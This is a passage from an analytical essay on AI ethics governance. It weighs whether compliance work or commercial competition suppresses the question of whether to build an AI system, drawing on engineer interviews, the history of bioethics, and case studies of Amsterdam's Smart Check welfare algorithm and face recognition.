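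They also found signs, from very small samples, that product staff can be largely unaware of their own company's ethics team. They contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A director at another large firm told them he had never needed the fairness team because the company was well managed and ethical issues rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

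However, the premise requires councillors, customers or regulators to become less likely to question a system once they hear about the mitigation, and a hollow ethics programme is not evidence that any of them believe in it. Researchers could test the premise by describing the welfare tool to two groups, telling only one about the repair, and asking both whether the office should use the tool. Hearing about the repair could instead make people more likely to question the tool, by alerting them to a problem they had never considered.

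Some of the added legitimacy would also be deserved, because a tool that wrongs fewer people is easier to justify, other things being equal. People are mistaken only if they think the repair answers an objection it did not address.

### 6. The people who do the work cannot refuse

Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They found what they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency" in every participant. The engineers recognised the harms their systems might do but could not act on what they knew. One engineer considered all the concerns valid but said "none of them get raised".

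The paper identifies five mechanisms. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example from the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility fragmentation | Engineers work at a distance from the people who use the system | The person who cleans the personnel records never meets a recruiter or an applicant |
| Compliance displacement | Tools and checkboxes take over from ethical judgement | The software passes a bias test, and the team closes the matter |
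| Incentive misalignment | Leaders reward speed over rigour | The team that delivers first gets the bonus |
| Financial displacement | Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation over time | An engineer who objected to the first product says nothing about the fifth |
| Institutional skill mismatch | Engineers have to make ethical judgements without the training for them | A statistician decides what counts as a fair reason to reject someone |

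Only compliance displacement is a form of crowding out. Incentive misalignment and financial displacement are about money and speed, and responsibility fragmentation comes from dividing the work. The study is therefore stronger evidence that engineers cannot act on their concerns than that compliance is the reason.

The study has the same complication as the evidence on metrics. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), an account of the research, reports that many engineers described safeguards they wanted to add but could not. Safeguards are a form of mitigation, so if companies blocked them too, mitigation was not simply growing at the expense of the question of whether to build. The researchers would probably reply that companies favour the appearance of mitigation over the substance, a practice the researchers call "compliance theatre".

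They conclude that more ethics training for engineers will not solve the problem. This is slightly at odds with the finding that engineers lack the training for the judgements they have to make, though they also recommend interdisciplinary teams, which would let other people share those judgements. The evidence is engineers' own accounts, and people may remember being more troubled than they appeared at the time. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey.

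Ali and colleagues found that even ethics specialists, whose job is closer to stopping a product, mostly had to rely on persuasion. A former engineer and ethics worker said that vice-presidents had no incentive to support a team that got in the way of a launch. Another had started his company's AI ethics work and then left, partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a product without the seniority or protection to do so safely. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships on which persuasion depended, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

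The need to persuade also affects which arguments people make. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is a clever way to get a product fixed, but it is nearly useless for arguing against the product, because some products should not exist even in their best form.

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or concerns about privacy. Ethics staff with real authority may have had less to complain about and so less reason to talk. But the interviews are consistent with a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not followed.

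Some writers would object to calling these people unable to refuse. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, argues that treating developers as central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents is morally unjustifiable, because it lets them not think about their own responsibilities. *The Engineer Does Not Bow* (2026) recalls a creed that the German engineering society VDI published in 1950, after engineers had helped the Nazi state commit atrocities. The creed declared that an engineer does not bow to people who disregard human rights.

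This objection is right about individuals. An engineer who cannot cancel a project can usually decline to work on it, though doing so may end their career. But if the company can find a replacement, the engineer avoids complicity without stopping the product. Google's employees had more success in 2018 because thousands of them objected together.

The premise also leaves out senior managers, who can refuse to build a product even if engineers and ethicists cannot. The argument still needs an explanation of why these managers don't ask whether to build it. Compliance work might reassure them, or they might not want to ask.

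### Is competition the real cause?

Commercial pressure could both increase compliance work and reduce deliberation about whether to build, without either change causing the other. A company racing its competitors releases more products, so it has more assessments to complete. It also attracts more attention from corporate customers and regulators, and hires staff to satisfy them. Meanwhile, it has less time to consider dropping a product and more to lose if it does.

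An invented example with 20 companies shows how misleading this could be. Ten are in highly competitive markets and seriously consider refusing 10 per cent of their proposals. The other ten face little competition and seriously consider refusing 50 per cent. In this example, compliance has no effect on these rates.

| | Companies with heavy compliance work | Companies with light compliance work |
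|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition | 8 companies, 10% | 2 companies, 10% |
| Little competition | 2 companies, 50% | 8 companies, 50% |
| Average | 18% | 42% |

Within each kind of market, heavy compliance work makes no difference to deliberation, but a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that compliance work cuts it by more than half.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that growing competition can make a company's real ethics structures lose their influence over decisions. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression". It differs from ethics washing because the company's commitments may be sincere. Frimpong examined public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and found that all four had visible ethics structures with limited authority. Competition shortened the time for review and gave the companies more to lose from delay.

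This account is plausible, but the study cannot establish the cause. Frimpong chose the companies partly because they faced strong competition and had been through public controversies over ethics. The study includes no company under little pressure, so it cannot show whether ethics staff there would have had more influence. Frimpong also did all the coding alone and used no interviews or internal records, and acknowledges these limitations. The evidence of conflict was thinner at Microsoft, yet Frimpong still treats the company as showing that well-developed ethics structures are at risk, which makes it hard to see what kind of company would have counted against the theory.

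The interviews by Ali and colleagues are better evidence against compliance as the main cause. Most of the people they spoke to described companies with little formal ethics process, and still found it hard to obstruct a launch. The few whose companies required early assessments were more positive. If compliance were the main obstacle, one would expect the reverse. However, the companies with little formal process still did some mitigation work, which could have crowded out the question on its own.

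The findings of Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that both explanations may be partly right. The ethics staff they describe talk about compliance because they lack power, but once compliance is the only language that works, concerns that don't fit it may disappear from view. Commercial pressure would then be the original cause, and compliance one of the ways it has its effect.

What critics should ask for depends on why companies seldom ask whether to build a product. If compliance work crowds out the question, companies could ask it more often by simplifying their paperwork or giving the question to a separate group. If competition is to blame, cutting the paperwork would make products less safe, and the question would still go unasked. In that case, a law that binds every competitor, or an ethics board with a veto, would be more likely to help.

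To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need cases in which competition varies while the rules stay the same. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) takes a similar approach to examine how competition affects illegal leniency at private firms that test vehicle emissions. For AI, one could compare companies with public bodies. A welfare office has no rivals, so if welfare offices with heavy compliance duties also never consider giving up their scoring tools, competition between companies cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers would have to allow for budget cuts, which could put similar pressure on these offices. They could also check whether the earlier debate over human genetic engineering narrowed in the same way, since it involved no race between AI companies.

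To isolate the effect of a compliance frame, researchers could give product teams the same proposal, ask half of them to complete a risk checklist and the other half simply to assess the proposal, and count how many in each group question whether the project should go ahead. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes a related study of whether developers become less likely to notice ethical issues when they work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write software. The first experiment would show whether a checklist can narrow people's attention for an afternoon, but not whether it does so over years in a company with launch dates and bonuses.

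The EU's postponed rules may provide a better test. Article 9's risk management duties will apply to hiring and welfare tools eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. If compliance crowds out deliberation, makers of hiring tools should less often consider refusing to build a system during those eight months, while makers of AI for regulated products should change less. If competition is the cause, the new duties should make little difference to either group. Companies will prepare in advance, which would make the groups harder to compare, so researchers would need records of proposed and rejected systems that start well before the first deadline.

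## An earlier case: the debate over human genetic engineering

The debate over human genetic engineering narrowed long before technology companies had ethics teams. The sociologist John H. Evans traces this change from the late 1950s to 1995 in *Playing God?* (2002). In the 1960s, scientists and theologians argued in public about what sort of human future to aim for. By the 1980s, participants in official discussions mostly took a few goals for granted and asked whether a technique served them. Critics of AI ethics describe a similar narrowing, but with much less evidence.

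### Thick and thin debates

Evans takes his main distinction from the German sociologist Max Weber. In a passage quoted in Ritola's review of the book, also titled *Playing God?*, Evans says an argument has *substantive rationality* if it is about whether an action is consistent with ultimate ends or values. People then debate ends and means together. An argument has *formal rationality* if it is about which means will best achieve ends that people already assume. Evans calls substantive debate "thick" and formal debate "thin".

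Suppose doctors could remove a gene for deafness from an embryo. In a thin debate, people would take the relief of suffering as the goal and ask whether the procedure was safe, whether the parents had consented and whether another method would work as well. In a thick debate, they would also ask whether deafness is something to get rid of, and whether parents should choose their children's traits at all.

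The distinction between thin and thick debates is different from the distinction between asking how to build something and asking whether to build it. A thin debate can end in refusal, because a procedure may be too dangerous to use, and a thick debate can end in approval. But a thin debate excludes some reasons for refusing. Its participants can show that a hiring tool doesn't work or that a cheaper alternative exists, but they treat the tool's purpose as settled.

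### How Evans studied the debate

Evans systematically analysed the literature on human genetic engineering and divided it into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications. He used citation patterns to work out who was allied with whom and what each group claimed. He also drew on texts and interviews from two commissions, one government and one United Methodist Church.

This is better evidence of a shift than anyone has offered for AI ethics, because it compares similar material across several decades. Evans's early findings also suggest that some secular arguments, including deontological ones, became marginal along with the religious ones. Deontological arguments hold that an act can be wrong in itself, whatever its consequences. If only religious arguments had faded, a general decline in religion might have been enough to explain the shift.

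Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, disputes how Evans sorted authors, complaining that he counts only those who argue in the formal way as bioethicists. This excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders of their field. If Wolpe is right, it is partly true by definition that bioethicists argue thinly. The objection weakens the claim about the debate as a whole less, since Ramsey's arguments would still be in the literature under another label.

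### From theologians to commissions

In the 1960s, scientists held many meetings about technologies such as organ transplantation, birth control and genetic engineering. Evans (2022), in *A Critical History of Bioethics*, describes the central theme as "Where are we taking ourselves with our new technological abilities?" Possible answers included perfecting humanity, obeying God and eliminating inequality. Theologians, whom the public then saw as the authorities on such matters, thought the scientists were intruding. The argument attracted public attention, and by 1968 Congress was holding hearings on whether to create a commission.

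Scientists feared that Congress would decide which experiments they could do. According to Wolpe, they began to say that they only wanted to treat disease, not to improve human beings. Lammers (2002) recounts in *Squelching moral debate* that they also suggested government advisory bodies, which would lack a regulator's powers.

In 1972 Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had left poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for 40 years to observe how the disease progressed. Two years later Congress created a commission and asked it to identify the basic ethical principles for research on human subjects.

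The commission's Belmont Report of 1978 named three principles and matched each with a procedure. Researchers would show respect for persons by obtaining informed consent, beneficence (doing good) by weighing risks against benefits, and justice by selecting subjects fairly. Bioethicists later expanded the list to autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice, an approach known as *principlism*. The commission said that Americans already generally accepted its principles, so people who used them did not have to defend them, and theologians who wanted to debate the goals of research had little reason to stay in the discussion.

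Evans thinks principlism lasted because it suited government. Unelected officials can't be seen to impose their own values, and he imagines the outcry if the director of the National Institutes of Health based policy on personal moral beliefs. A short, fixed list of principles looks like a set of rules, and balancing them looks like a calculation. *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (Evans, 2000) connects this with the Western idea that people far from a public decision should be able to understand and check it. The principles also fitted liberal law, and doctors and scientists already held most of them.

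The effect is clearest in the debate over germline engineering, which makes changes that a person's descendants inherit. Someone who believes that human beings should not have this power has to restate the objection as harm to an individual. Evans reports that, apart from safety, the best version bioethicists found was that people who do not yet exist have not consented to the experiment. This is a poor substitute for an argument about what one generation owes the next. Supporters had no such difficulty. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* quotes Fletcher and Anderson, who justified the search for germline cures by appealing directly to beneficence and non-maleficence.

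Evans attributes the change to particular groups competing for authority over the subject. He rejects two other explanations. One is that a more diverse democracy had to give up arguing about ultimate ends. The other is that formal reasoning inevitably replaces substantive reasoning as societies modernise.

The debate may have narrowed because the technology came closer, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. In 1965 nobody could treat a patient by altering a gene, so there was no procedure to assess for safety. Once treatments looked likely, people had good reason to discuss safety and consent, whether or not a commission was listening.

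### Weak arguments and plural societies

Ritola objects that Evans often seems to equate substantive rationality with the deontological view. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can also argue about which results are worth wanting. A consequentialist might oppose genetic enhancement because it would deepen inequality, and then defend equality as an end. Ritola is right, but Evans's definition already allows for this, since a debate is thick if its ends are open to argument, whatever moral theory the participants hold.

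Ritola's more serious complaint is that Evans, by concentrating on institutions, pays too little attention to whether the lost arguments were any good. If any interference with nature counts as "playing God", people do it every day, and if only supernatural acts count, nobody can. Perhaps the phrase lost influence because nobody could say what it meant. Evans's general answer, on his web page *What is Bioethics?*, is that whether an argument counts as good depends on its social context. But if that were the whole truth, it would be hard to see why a thin debate is worse than a thick one. In AI ethics too, critics should check that an objection didn't fail on its merits before they say that compliance crowded it out.

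Wolpe doubts that public commissions should debate ultimate ends. He argues that in a liberal democracy, that discussion belongs in newspapers, in pulpits and around watercoolers. People who disagree about God can still agree that researchers should ask for consent, but a commission that announced the purpose of human life would speak for only some of them. He adds that bioethicists do argue about ends, almost endlessly, in their journals and in public.

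Evans partly agrees in a later chapter (2022), where he says that debate about ends survives in what he calls cultural bioethics, which addresses the public and has no direct connection to policy. His remaining disagreement with Wolpe is mostly about whether this separation from policy is a problem. There is some reason to think it is, because research continues while its purpose goes undiscussed, and that favours the people who want to do the research.

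Evans also doubts that the four principles are as neutral as they look, and calls their appeal "pseudo-democratic". As a remedy, he suggests that bioethicists work with social scientists to find out which values citizens use when they think about new technologies, according to Commonweal's review of his later book, *The History and Future of Bioethics*. Officials would then have better grounds for saying that the public shares their vocabulary, but this wouldn't settle whether the values that most people hold are the right ones.

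Evans's data end in 1995, before the most interesting test of his explanation, the President's Council on Bioethics. George W. Bush created the council, which from 2002 to 2009 debated ends at length and devoted a whole session to a short story by Nathaniel Hawthorne. His order freed it from having to reach a consensus. *On Bioethics in Public*, a council member's memoir in The New Atlantis, says that the council's agreements were relatively rare and that such an inquiry is unlikely to produce many policy recommendations.

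A government audience therefore does not always make a debate thin. The pressure toward thin debate may come from having to agree on a recommendation that officials can apply. Thick debate also had a political downside, since critics accused Bush of filling the council with conservatives. The memoir rejects that charge, but its author was a council member and is hardly a neutral judge.

### Winner's warning about "risk"

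In his 1980s book *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argues that critics of a technology can lose ground just by accepting the word "risk". People call a deep pit beside the path to a school a hazard, and they fill it in or fence it off. A risk is something people often choose to take in the hope of gain. So critics who call a practice a risk tacitly accept that it brings some benefit and that they receive a share of it. They then have to prove the size of the harm to a scientific standard, usually while the practice continues. Winner concludes that some groups can expect to lose this debate "by the very act of entering" it.

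In the hiring example, the supplier can answer an applicant's complaint about the risk of bias by lowering the error rate, but that doesn't address a complaint that nobody read her application. Kaminski later raised the same worry, arguing that risk regulation tends to take a technology's use for granted.

Winner thinks the word "risk" did suit the early worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because nobody knew how likely a laboratory accident was. He feared that people would also discuss human genetic engineering in terms of risk, although the escape of a lethal germ matters less there than what it means to take control of human evolution. He could imagine a rule under which new genetic changes would be approved quickly unless someone showed a substantial, quantifiable risk. The germline debate that Evans describes came fairly close to this,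 although consent counted as well as safety.

The example of the pit makes Winner's case look easier than it is, because nobody needs a pit. A factory that pollutes a river may also make medicines, and calling its waste a hazard does not remove the conflict between the harm and the benefit. Calling something a risk may presuppose that it has a benefit, but calling it a hazard can just as easily suggest that nothing would be lost by stopping it. Winner's more modest advice, to consider other descriptions of a problem before settling on "risk", avoids both mistakes.

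### What carries over to AI ethics

AI ethics takes its vocabulary almost unchanged from bioethics. Morley and colleagues found five principles in AI ethics documents. Four are the principles of bioethics, and the fifth is that AI should be explainable.

People also translated their objections in similar ways. Ethics staff at technology companies got results when they presented a concern as a matter of compliance or product quality, much as opponents of germline engineering had to present theirs as harm or lack of consent. In both cases people could still hold the original objection, but it had little effect in that form. The demand for arguments that outsiders can check also has a counterpart in AI. A regulator can check an error rate against a threshold set in advance, as the EU's Article 9 will require, much more easily than it can judge a product's purpose.

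Other parts of Evans's explanation do not fit AI ethics. Theologians had public authority over the ends of medicine before they lost it, but no group ever had such authority in computing. Evans also shows that the debate over genetic engineering began as a thick one, which nobody has shown for AI ethics.

The audience is also different. Officials need to look neutral, but a chief executive can cancel a product out of personal conviction if the board and investors accept it. Evans's account of why officials like calculable arguments therefore explains AI regulation better than it explains company decisions, where commercial pressure matters more. His case still shows that a debate can narrow without companies racing to market, although he thinks professions were competing for authority.

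Bioethics also became a profession with fixed tasks, whereas Ratti argues that no AI ethicist can currently claim to cover all the questions and methods of AI ethics. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports Mittelstadt's view that AI ethics is not currently comparable to medical ethics. The most important difference is probably the power to refuse. American institutions that receive government research money must have a review board for studies on people. Its members may argue only in terms of consent, risk and fair selection, but they can block a study, a power that most ethics staff at AI companies do not have over products.

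In 1974, Congress assigned the question of principles to a commission, while EU legislators banned some uses of AI themselves. But Congress also set a limit itself in 1995, when it barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos.

Researchers could apply Evans's method to AI by sampling writing on AI ethics from each year, recording whether each text argues for its ends or assumes them, and tracing who cites whom. This could show whether the published debate has become thinner, but not what happens in product meetings.

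## Four systems and the questions asked about them

Journalists and auditors have documented a few AI systems closely enough to show who asked whether they should exist and what happened as a result. Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications is the best documented. Face recognition, emotion recognition and Amazon's hiring software are less well documented but ended differently. All four became well known because something went wrong, so they are not a fair sample of AI projects.

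### Smart Check and the people it would score

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. The investigation may delay payment. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection of welfare applications to investigate. It was meant to flag fewer applications, with a larger share of them containing errors. The main account of the project is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of a story that Guo, Geiger and Braun wrote for MIT Technology Review. The city had good reason to be careful. Officials using an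 algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the national scandal led the Dutch government to resign in 2021.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, made the first organised objection. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the city should discontinue the experiment. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on a research platform for the city, gives the council's reasons. The council thought that some of the model's inputs, such as year of birth, were discriminatory. It considered processing applicants' personal data in this way disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that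 the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

Only the first of these objections concerned the model's design, and the city acted on it by removing age and some other inputs. The city then continued with the project, and the Participation Council stopped taking part. The city had treated the council's answer about whether to build the model as design advice. The council gave that answer before anyone knew how biased the model was, because the city did not run it on recent applications until May 2022.

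Other advisers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### How the city tried to make the model fair

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, which lets staff see what raised an applicant's score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The inputs did not include gender or nationality, and the designers tried to avoid close substitutes such as postal codes. The city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

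The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, all of them cases that caseworkers had already found suspicious. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology published by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated the project, notes that these cases were unusual because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

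To judge fairness, the city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. The original model's results show how much depended on this choice:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
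| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were in order, the gap was about 70 per cent. By the last measure, Dutch applicants were worse off. The city preferred its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The first model also wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. Unusually, the city then tested its caseworkers for bias as well. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

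The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between a migration background and errors.

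After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in both groups. The team had not tried to correct other gaps. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth checking.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the result, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The bias test was serious, since failing it would have ended the project. But passing it also counted as permission to continue, although the city had not resolved the objections about personal data and democratic control that the Participation Council had raised a year earlier. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every tool recommended for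 responsible AI and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, this time with consequences for the people it flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. The model also led to more investigations than the old process, though its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

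The excess investigations probably occurred because the city had set the threshold too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the model treated men and women alike. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the pilot wrongly flagged a much larger share of people.

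The city's account is different. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts may differ partly because, as Lighthouse reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published its data and code. But data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests themselves, and they could not fully reproduce the city's own earlier results.

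The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended that the city give it up, arguing that it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city council agreed to end the project on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, but both the newsroom's methodology and the city's account support the earlier dates.

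The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had expected the model to save €2.4 million a year, so a working Smart Check would have paid for itself in less than three months. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have spent the money on staff to talk to the people it was trying to reach.

### Would a fair pilot have answered the Participation Council?

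Suppose the pilot had met all its targets, with equal shares of wrongly flagged people, fewer investigations and more errors found.

The complaint about discrimination would have lost most, but not all, of its force. In the data behind the table above, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had brought both groups to 13.7 per cent on its chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants who needed none.

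The complaint about proportionality can mean two things. If the Participation Council thought the city investigated too many people for nothing, a good pilot would have answered it. The city made this argument in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, which says that a more accurate model makes needless investigations less common. But the council also objected to processing everyone's data to find a few irregularities, and a fairer model would still have scored every applicant. This kind of objection carries legal weight in the Netherlands. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, an earlier national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful under the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects private life, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts.

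Answering the complaint about democratic control would have required giving citizens a say, through a vote or some other means, which no test result could do.

So even a successful pilot would have left much of the objection unanswered. De Koning, who was on the other side of the dispute, seems to agree, since he believed the Participation Council as a whole would never have supported the idea. He attributed this to emotion and fear of another scandal, but two of the council's reasons had nothing to do with whether the model would fail.

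Surveys suggest that this attitude is common. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. In Britain, many participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI was just as fast and accurate. Participants considered hypothetical decisions about granting benefits, which is not quite what Smart Check did.

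It is less certain what the city would have done with a good result. Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping was that the city could not rule out discrimination, and a clean pilot would have removed that reason. According to the register entry, the city would determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for Amsterdammers, and good figures would have suggested that it was. The city council could still have refused, and de Zwart would still have objected to judging citizens by data about past behaviour. But the project would probably have continued, with the council's objections from March 2022 still unresolved. IJmker worried that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions it had yet to settle, such as when profiling is justified.

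Stopping the model did not settle them either. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the decision "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council did not dispute the bias and said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

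Amsterdam remained willing to use algorithms. In October 2023, a month before Groot Wassink's announcement, the city's executive told its auditors that giving them up entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025 the city has used a tool that identifies which requests for local tax relief qualify (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*). That tool also processes the data of people on low incomes, but its purpose is to find people to help. De Zwart had asked why the city didn't build something similar to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

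The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after the model ended. It did so because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly, according to the decision published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check. The city has since set up a new advisory council of up to twelve members, with at least six seats reserved for welfare clients or their organisations.

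### Face recognition

Nabil Hassein objected to face recognition before the audit that made its errors famous. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) accepted that the software often failed to detect Black people's faces, but did not want companies to fix this. In a passage quoted in *Research Post #3*, he suggested that Black people may gain some temporary advantage from staying partly hidden from a racist state. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, quoted by Greene and colleagues, similarly warned against confusing inclusion in surveillance systems "with justice and equality".

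The audit, *Gender Shades*, appeared in February 2018. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and tested whether products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell the women from the men. The products misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Classifying a person's gender is a different task from identifying the person, but the results gave buyers good reason to doubt the technology as a whole.

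The companies responded quickly. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent at Face++ and from 34.7 to 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women. Mitigation worked, and public embarrassment seems to have been a large part of the reason.

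The repair could itself burden the people it was meant to help. An essay published by the AI Now Institute describes how Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta were offered five-dollar gift cards for scans of their faces. It questions whether anyone should collect more data about people who are already heavily watched.

Hassein is right that accuracy is no benefit to someone who should not be under surveillance, but errors can also harm that person. A system may protect people when it overlooks them, but it can also match them to somebody else. University at Buffalo (2024) notes that police using the software have falsely identified a number of people of colour as suspects, and that some were wrongly arrested and charged, in at least one case with murder. Better software should reduce this harm, but it would also make it easier to track people correctly. A Black resident of a heavily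 policed area could reasonably want to be neither misidentified nor tracked, and only a refusal to use the system would achieve both.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. The same month, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. By then Microsoft had nearly closed the gap that the audit found, but fixing the errors had not ended the debate, which the audit had probably helped to keep going. Of the three companies, only IBM left the market, and Microsoft still treated police use as acceptable under the right law.

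In 2026 the British government is following a similar course, but without waiting for the law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced independent tests for bias, a requirement that use be proportionate, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology if it broke the rules. It also describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans with live face recognition, and reports that a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months and that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. Without figures for similar areas, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

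The public consultation that preceded these plans asked which technologies the rules should cover, who should follow them, when police should use the technology and what safeguards it needed, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). People could answer "never" when asked when police should use the technology, but the government wanted a framework that would let police adopt more of it. McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that the government's immigration officers have their own rules, which include accuracy thresholds and limits on watchlists.

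American lawmakers still argue about whether to allow face recognition at all. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 five Democratic members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from using it unless Congress explicitly authorised it. The bill would also withhold some federal grants from states that did not pass similar bans. In New Jersey, by contrast, the sponsors of a bill on police use want to learn how officers use the software before deciding on restrictions, according to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026).

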